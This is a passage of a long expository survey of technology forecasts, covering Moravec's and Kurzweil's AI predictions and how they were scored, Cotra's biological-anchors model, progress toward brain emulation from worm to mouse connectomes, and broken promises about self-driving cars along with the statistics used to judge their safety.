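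Moravec's writing from the period supports his defenders. In *After Life*, a year after the book, he treated software as a separate problem and expected robots with a working model of the world "perhaps by 2020". Around 2030 these would begin to merge with reasoning programs from the rest of the AI industry. In 1998 he added that nobody was likely to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available. He forecast a supercomputer for 2010 and human-level machines for 2030 or later, and the second date has not yet arrived.

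Moravec's forecasts for the first general-purpose robots failed. In 1989 he expected affordable ones in about ten years, first in factories and then in homes, where buyers would choose programs for them as they did for personal computers. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) moved this first generation to between 2000 and 2010 and predicted three more at ten-year intervals, ending with robots of human competence between 2030 and 2040. Households did start buying robot vacuum cleaners in 2002, but these cannot also cook or weed the garden. He had estimated that the first generation would need only a billion instructions a second. Ordinary computers passed that speed around 2000, but the software was not ready.

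### Kurzweil's dates

In the Psychology Today article, Kurzweil described minds living on in computers after their bodies had died, and wrote, "Within 30 years, the minds in those computers may just be our own." The article first appeared on 2 February 2000, so the 30 years end in 2030, although his website dates its reprint to April 2001. Like Moravec, he distinguished hardware from intelligence, calling the brain's processing power "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the rest to come from billions of scanning machines the size of blood cells, which would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection.

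He supported this with another trend, that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade, or about 176 over 30 years. But small enough parts do not by themselves make a machine that can read a synapse and transmit the data, and no such machine exists in 2026.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is easier to check because it lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For 2009 he expected, among other things, that three-dimensional chips and computers in clothing and jewellery would be common, and that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys. For 2019 he expected much more, including phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to fool people into thinking the caller was in the room.

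### Two scores for the same book

Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them. Each volunteer worked down a randomly ordered list and rated at least ten statements, and one rated them all. They could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong and colleagues report that 27% of the 531 ratings were true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false and 11% impossible to decide. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports harsher ratings from a second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, but that group did not work from randomised lists.

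Kurzweil scored himself far higher for the same year. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get 86%, which admirers have repeated. *Futurist predictions*, an independent review of several forecasters' records, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling the figure "stunning".

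Timing explains little of the difference. Kurzweil argued that his predictions were for whole decades, not single years, so he counted some that came true a few years late as essentially correct. But he counted only 12 this way, and Armstrong had also allowed two extra years.

The wording of Kurzweil's predictions explains more of the disagreement over them. He counted a phone in a shirt pocket as a computer embedded in clothing, and he included music players and cameras when he judged whether most portable computers lacked keyboards. He counted three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" because most image sensors and tiny mechanical devices on chips had stacked parts, while citing a forecast that one important kind would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. An engineer might accept some of these readings, but a reader in 1999 deciding what to build or buy would have understood most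 of the predictions differently. Armstrong had told his raters to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to such a reader.

The two sides also divided the text differently. Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same material and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. One of Armstrong's volunteers gave an example of how much the division can affect the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that most local roads would still be conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives a hit rate of 50% for a passage whose only surprising claim was wrong.

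Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures and did not know what was already on the market. Armstrong's raters could not have picked out failures, since they were given every statement in random order, but some of them may not have known the market. Even if every rating except a flat "false" counted in his favor, Kurzweil would score only 68%. For a higher score, the raters would have to be plainly mistaken in many cases.

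Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They may be right, but nobody collected forecasts from other engineers in 1999, so there is nothing to compare the figure with.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. He had 34 volunteers assess 105 statements, told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, and collected 3,078 ratings. The volunteers judged 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with 10% undecided, as Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported. The share judged true or weakly true had fallen from 42% to 24%. All the raters agreed on only five statements, which they judged false, and most of these were about virtual reality.

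Kurzweil could be defended as right about the direction but a decade or two early. Most of his predictions, once true, will stay true, so a new count in 2029 would probably give him a higher score whether or not his method was sound. His prediction that most meetings and lessons would take place at a distance was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic, although the technology was nearly the same.

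### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computation needed to run a brain. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, because neural networks first have to learn from examples, which takes far more computation than running them once. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she started with the brain's computation and worked out what it would cost to train a neural network of that power with 2020 methods. She then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets in later years.

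Cotra combined several estimates of the computation needed for training, called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. A low anchor is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, and the highest is all the computation done by every animal's nervous system during evolution. This gave a probability distribution with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

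She has since moved her median to 2040, and many forecasters now give even earlier dates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the difference to the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra assumed it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the research group Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure is 200%.

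A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose training transformative AI takes a trillion times as much effective computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that would take about 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it would take about 12 years, until 2032. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate. On Moravec's still slower trend, it would have moved the date by nearly seven years. Critics of Cotra's report argued a good deal about the brain, but the growth rate had a larger effect on her answer.

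Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task by 2020.

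A revised version of Cotra's model that uses Epoch's numbers gives a date of 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting so few numbers brings the model into line with current opinion. But this agreement is weak evidence, because current opinion is also a forecast. Cotra's original distribution has not failed, since she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031.

### "The trick that never works"

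Yudkowsky calls this way of dating AI "the trick that never works" in the subtitle of his essay. He compares it to noticing that a brain uses about 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive when computers use 20 watts. A brain and a program turn computation into thought by different means, so he sees no reason they should need similar amounts of computation. Better methods would also reduce the amount a program needs, and he thinks people can rarely predict a new method's arrival more than two years ahead.

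He expected Cotra's defenders to reply that Moravec had made an obvious mistake by leaving out training. He answered that the mistake looks obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning, the kind of neural network training that now dominates AI. He argued that each generation understands the brain in terms of its own methods, and that Cotra's estimate might look as dated as Moravec's after the next change of method. He also thought her dates were too late.

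Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, gave the best reply in the comments. He argued that over the history of AI, available computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Forecasters should give the most attention to the input that changes by far the most, even if it is not the only cause of progress. Chess fits this argument. In the 1980s Kurzweil forecast that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue met that date. By then programmers had a method, unavailable to Simon in 1957, that played better on faster machines.

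Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI safety, doubted that hardware could explain so much. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let a chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that more computing power improves each method only up to a limit, and that new methods mainly raise this limit. If researchers always find the next method soon after the hardware can support it, computing power will still predict progress fairly well.

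Christiano had commissioned chess experiments that support both sides. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware, it could have won for well under a thousandth of the cost, so hardware had contributed more to reaching the 1995 level of play. But 1995 software could not reach the 2015 level on any practical amount of hardware, so better software mattered more for reaching that level.

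### Evidence since 2022

Since the exchange, developers have trained language models with far more computation, and the models have improved greatly. Alexander concludes that progress has been about as smooth as Cotra assumed and that the change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened. The closest thing to such a change came in 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander also gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning succeeded early or because someone found a better method.

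This is good evidence for Shulman's view that more computing power, used with a suitable method, brings more capability. It is weaker evidence of how much of the improvement computing power caused, because companies also hired more researchers and collected more data in the same years. By Epoch's figures, better algorithms contributed nearly as much to each year's growth as additional computation did.

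The same evidence gives little support for using the brain to estimate how much computing a human-level machine needs. At Moravec's 1998 rate of 100 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At Kurzweil's rate, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵, close to outside estimates for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Neither model could do the full range of a 30-year-old's intellectual work. Either both men underestimated the brain's computing power, or a neural network learns much less from each operation than a child does.

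## Simulating whole brains, 2005 to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to predict when a computer would be as fast as a brain. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would also require a model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Since 2005 neuroscientists have learned a good deal about what such a model must contain. In 2009 one of them, Henry Markram, said he could build a human brain in ten years.

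### What an emulation needs

An emulation needs four things:

- A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which.
- The properties of each cell and synapse, such as how easily a neuron fires, and whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell and how strongly.
- A model of how these properties change as the animal learns, and as hormones and other chemicals alter the way its neurons respond.
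- A test that compares the model's activity and behaviour with the animal's, preferably in situations that nobody used to build the model.

Researchers map the connectome from electron microscope images of dead tissue. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers learn the properties of the cells mostly from living tissue, by recording neurons while the animal does something or by stimulating one neuron and watching the others.

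A connectome alone isn't enough to predict how neurons will behave. Suppose neurons A and B each have ten synapses onto neuron C. When A and B both fire, C will probably fire if both excite it, but it may stay silent if A excites it and B inhibits it. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, and electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that determines whether a synapse excites or inhibits.

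*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct test of whether the roundworm's wiring predicts how signals travel between its neurons. Experimenters activated cells with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse.

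Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

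### Markram's ten years

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He was cautious at first. "It may not be completed in our lifetime," he said in 2006, as quoted in Boston University's *Mind over matter*.

In July 2009 Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years". He said that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to give the talk. Fildes reported the speech for BBC News in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*.

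Between the two statements, Markram's team had simulated a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. To reach 100 billion in ten years, the model would have had to double in size every five months. The team had worked out typical connections from samples of tissue instead of mapping the column's wiring, so a larger version built the same way would have been a generic brain and not a copy of anyone's.

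Markram's forecast was false on any reading, even though he said "can" rather than "will" and didn't specify what the finished brain would have to do, apart from appearing as a hologram. On the tenth anniversary, Orbiter (2019) concluded, "He did not succeed." Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

Markram could be strict about other people's claims. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. The program had as many simplified neurons as a cat's cortex, but not the wiring of any cat. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer accusing Modha of "mass deception", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*

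### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's next, much larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship research programmes. In the project's first year he said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which moved his deadline from 2019 to about 2023. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal" (*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American, reprinted from a 2023 Nature feature).

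The grant proposal was more careful than the public promise. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024), written for the European Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, reports that the proposal promised to provide computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", with no date for the emulation. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had a similar gap between the engineers' plan and the public promise.

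The project planned to spend €1.19 billion over ten years but received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* states that the sum includes contributions from partners.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter (Bio-IT World, *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists*, 2014). More than 800 eventually signed it, according to a 2015 article in Scientific American.

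The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) objected to an "overly narrow approach" and to poor management, but did not argue that simulating a brain was impossible. Its signatories threatened to boycott the associated grants. One of them, the Nobel laureate Edvard Moser, made the scientific objection separately in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*. He said that anyone simulating a brain has to start with a hypothesis about how it works, and that feeding data into a supercomputer would not supply one.

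A mediation committee of 27 scientists largely agreed with the critics. In March 2015 it found the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). The Commission's reviewers told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", according to The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. The board dissolved Markram's executive committee, brought back cognitive research and put more of the project's effort into shared data and software.

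When the project ended in September 2023, it had produced:

- a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions;
- EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can share data and run models;
- a model of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses;
- personalised models of patients' brains, which surgeons were testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients.

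Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Nature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The hippocampus model contains about one in 20,000 of the brain's neurons. The epilepsy models cover the whole brain but describe the average activity of large groups of cells, not single neurons. Doctors may find them useful, but Markram promised a different kind of model.

Pipa and colleagues are much more positive, partly because they think the project's goal was to build infrastructure. By that measure it did well, exceeding nine of its fifteen performance targets. But the forecast of a simulated human brain failed, and the funding shortfall is a poor excuse, because researchers have not yet emulated even a worm.

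### Three hundred neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The work took 15 years. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the job, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also combined data from several worms, including a larva and a male, so the diagram did not describe any single animal.

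Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, and any modern computer can run a model of 300 neurons. If hardware and wiring were enough, someone would have emulated the worm decades ago. Researchers planned complete models in the late 1990s. The volunteer project OpenWorm has been working on one since 2011, and its simulated worm can crawl. In the 2015 Nautilus article that quotes Moser, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science called the lack of a complete model of the worm the "dirty secret" of neuroscience.

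The most advanced attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024. It connects 136 neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The researchers checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Many different settings might give similar activity, so a good fit doesn't show that the model's synapses match a real worm's.

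Better recordings would narrow down the possibilities, but they are hard to make because the worm bends as it moves, which makes each neuron difficult to follow. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 measurements a second. Another group pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. The group's results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

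Worm neurons also communicate through more than 300 small proteins called neuropeptides, and none of the models includes them. As of September 2025, no model had reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

Brain emulation has perhaps been neglected, and more money would probably have sped it up. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, and Stephen Larson, who long led OpenWorm, has called for a large institute devoted to the worm. But even a well-funded project in 1995 would have lacked the tools. Researchers did not develop a way to activate chosen worm neurons with light until 2005, and they still cannot record the worm's whole nervous system at once.

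### The fly that walked to a banana

In October 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model using a very simple kind of neuron:

1. Each neuron has a voltage, which drifts back to a resting value when nothing happens.
2. When a connected neuron fires, the voltage rises or falls. The size of the change depends on the number of synapses between the two, and its direction depends on which chemical the software thinks the first neuron releases.
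3. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

The model's neurons differ only in their connections. Even so, when Shiu's team switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active in the model. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for cleaning the antennae. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a fair amount of simple, inborn behaviour.

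In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to slices of banana, stops to groom, and eats. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented the fly as the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours. The chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation research, and the posts got millions of views.

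A few days later the company explained the system much more soberly in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's model, and other laboratories had built the visual system and the body. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the software activates the brain model's taste neurons and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. Two steer, one sets the forward speed and one controls feeding.

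These signals go to separate programs that move the legs, which engineers had trained to imitate the way real flies walk. Eon's team also chose by hand how much a given neuron's activity should turn the fly. The demonstration uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain. The company calls the simulated fly's vision "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones.

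Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it shows how little of the behaviour in the video comes from the connectome. Any program that sent sensible signals could have steered the same body to the banana. A useful test would be to scramble the brain's wiring, leave everything else unchanged and see how much worse the simulated fly does.

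Critics quickly rejected the word "upload", including several who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies called for agreed definitions and success criteria before anyone makes such claims. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* discussed what uploading an animal would involve. In June another group published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, not only its brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour. Eon had replaced those circuits with its trained programs.

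Shiu belongs to the Eon team and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report* with four others, so neither Eon's account nor the report is an independent assessment of his model. Neither exaggerates it, though. Eon writes that its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2025 a group of American laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but its 523 million synapses are ten times as many as the fly's. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The map is unusually valuable because researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse was alive. But it covers 0.2% of the brain, and most of the cells that send signals into this region lie outside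 it.

The table compares the three maps with what mapping whole mammalian brains would require. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping one neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map, adjusted for inflation, and at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The last two rows use the zebrafish cost, which is optimistic because mammalian neurons are much larger and harder to trace.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Image data | Cost |
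|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 300 | 5,000 | 4–12 TB if imaged today | About $5 million |
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 50 million | About 100 TB | About 33 person-years of proofreading, plus the imaging |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³, 2025 | 120,000 | 523 million | 1,600 TB | Part of a programme of about $100 million |
| Whole mouse brain (not done) | 70 million | Hundreds of billions | 1 million TB | $7 billion |
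| Whole human brain (not done) | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 2–2.8 billion TB | $10 trillion |

### Faster computers, slower biology

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. One current graphics chip is fast enough but holds only 0.288 terabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips with fast links between them. Researchers have already run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters of such chips, using highly simplified neurons and made-up connections. Memory and the links between chips remain obstacles for large brains, but processing speed is no longer the main one.

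Software now does most of the tracing that White's team did with pens, and the newest methods have made proofreading about as cheap as imaging, but people still have to preserve, slice and photograph the tissue. Based on the figures for the worm and the zebrafish, the cost of mapping a neuron fell 165-fold in about 39 years, or halved roughly every five years. On Moravec's trend, computing became about 700,000 times cheaper over the same period.

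If the cost of mapping keeps halving every five years or so, a human connectome will cost $1 billion in about 2095. This calculation rests on two data points, and AI may well speed up the decline. Even so, it is misleading to predict when a brain will be emulated from the price of computing alone, because mapping has been getting cheaper much more slowly.

Recording activity in living brains is even harder. Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in the worm, where the best recordings reach about half. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. A living brain tolerates only limited light, heat and surgery, whereas a dead one can be imaged for years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of structure to keep growing while recordings fall behind.

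One proposal is to measure everything in worms, flies and young zebrafish, learn how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply those rules to mammals, whose cells nobody can record in full. The plan makes sense, but it depends on the rules carrying over from one species to another. The worm is a doubtful guide, since many of its neurons use graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in mammals. Zebrafish, which are vertebrates, may be more useful.

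### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). They asked when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human so closely that its behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The medians were:

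| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These forecasts are far more cautious than Markram's, or than Kurzweil's expectation of uploaded minds by 2030. They also include the probabilities and the definition that his forecast lacked. But they are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists the survey reached replied, and about a quarter of those did not finish.

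The 90% dates are probably too confident. In the same survey, the median estimate was a 62% chance that a complete map of an animal's brain, together with detailed recordings of its cells, would be enough in theory to make an emulation that reproduces its long-term memories. Someone that doubtful about the method should not be 90% sure of a human emulation by 2200, unless they expect a different method to work. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report medians for each question separately, so the gap may partly come from different people's answers. Some respondents may also have assumed that emulation is possible when they gave dates.

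The survey suggests that neuroscientists do not agree on what to record, which is a more basic bottleneck than the shortage of recordings. About 70% thought that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths. But only 46% agreed that someone could in principle read even one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included all its molecules, and 32% disagreed. If memory depends on the exact mix of proteins at each synapse, the electron microscope maps made so far lack essential information. A faster computer could not recover it, just as larger memory chips could not have made British Telecom's Soul Catcher work.

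Eon wants to build a full digital emulation of a mouse brain within two years, by about March 2028, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, a report from March 2026. The median neuroscientist gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2045. Somebody would first have to map a whole mouse brain, which has 500 times the volume of the largest piece anyone has published a map of.

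## Self-driving cars and automated radiology, 2012 to 2026

In a Google video from March 2012, a self-driving car takes Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, to a Taco Bell and a dry cleaner's while he sits in the driver's seat. Google had carefully programmed the route beforehand. By 2016, neural networks recognised objects in photographs so well that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The technology worked in both cases, and people who had seen it work expected it to be in general use within a few years. Driverless taxis took longer than that, and American hospitals are short of radiologists in 2026.

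### Promises of driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering association, grades self-driving technology by how much it still needs a person:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road all the time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in some conditions and may ask the person to take over.
- Level 4: the car never needs a person to take over, but it works only in certain areas or weather.
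- Level 5: the car can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

Companies often did not state a level, so the table lists the level that best fits their words. In 2016, Google's project became Waymo, a separate company under the same parent.

| Promise | Level | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: co-founder Sergey Brin says you can "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people can experience it | 4 | 2017 | Volunteers near Phoenix rode with a safety driver from 2017; driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
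| Nissan, 2013: "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles" | Unclear | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance at Level 2 |
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume "SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 4 | 2021 | Missed; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2016: Elon Musk says a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | 4 or 5 | End of 2017 | Missed |
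| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 4 | 2019 | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a potential million trips a day | 4 | About 2022 | Far short, though "up to" and "potential" make it less than a promise |
| Tesla, 2019: Musk says "over a million robotaxis" will be on the road next year | 4 or 5 | 2020 | Missed; a small service with staff on board began in 2025 |

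Brin's forecast came true on time if rides with an employee behind the wheel count, and three years late otherwise. Nissan's promise can't be scored fairly because "Autonomous Drive" could mean anything from Level 2 upwards.

These promises are famous partly because they failed, so they may make the industry's record look worse than it was. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026), who wrote the 1988 column on expert systems, revisits a larger set of 20 predictions by major executives that he charted in 2017. Eighteen had reached their target dates, and by his count none had come true, even late. He is a strict judge, because he does not accept a car as self-driving if it sometimes needs help from a person in a remote office.

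Musk was still missing deadlines in 2025. In October he said that Tesla's service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he lowered the target to double the existing fleet, or about 60 cars by Brooks's figures.

Waymo's recent promises have been much more reliable. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It then promised five more American cities for 2026 and opened in more than five. By the time it made these promises, Waymo was forecasting the expansion of a service it already ran every day, which is far easier than forecasting when an untried service will work.

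### How many miles show that a car is safe

In August 2012 Google announced that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so at that rate a driver would average 0.57 crashes in 300,000 miles and have a 57% chance of none. Google's cars also had trained staff on board who could take over when something went wrong.

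Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as people. The simplest version assumes that nobody dies during the test:

1. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ.
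2. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, drive until a fleet with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. This means solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. The solution is n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F).
4. For human drivers, F is 0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

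Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test driving them before release. They recommended simulations and pilot schemes, and warned that some uncertainty would remain. A careful company therefore had to start with a few cars in one area and expand slowly. Carmakers that promised high volume by 2021 had left little time for this.

Waymo, which carries passengers, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this amounts to about 180 crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be chance. The death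 rate is less certain because deaths are rare and because fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars, including one in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo in stopped traffic.

The choice of human benchmark affects the comparison more than chance does. Waymo's figure for human drivers is nearly five times the national rate of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. Comparing crashes on the same streets is fairer to a city taxi, since city driving involves more crashes per mile than motorway driving. But Waymo compiled the comparison itself and has an interest in the result.

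### Rare situations

A self-driving car that never makes a mistake in common situations can still be dangerous because of rare ones. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each of which comes up once in 100 million miles. The car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles. If it crashes in one out of ten, it crashes every 100,000 miles, about five times as often as a human driver.

Engineers can fix the situations they know about. But in 1.3 million miles, a fleet would encounter only about 130 of the 10,000 kinds, nearly all of them just once, and fixing all 130 would reduce crashes by 1.3%. In 271 million miles, it would encounter about 93% of the kinds at least once. Early demonstrations could therefore look almost perfect while most of the work remained, and a large fleet can expose problems that a small one would miss. Real roads are harder than this example because some situations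 are much rarer and new ones keep appearing. In *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars* (2023), Brooks recalls writing about such edge cases in 2017.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

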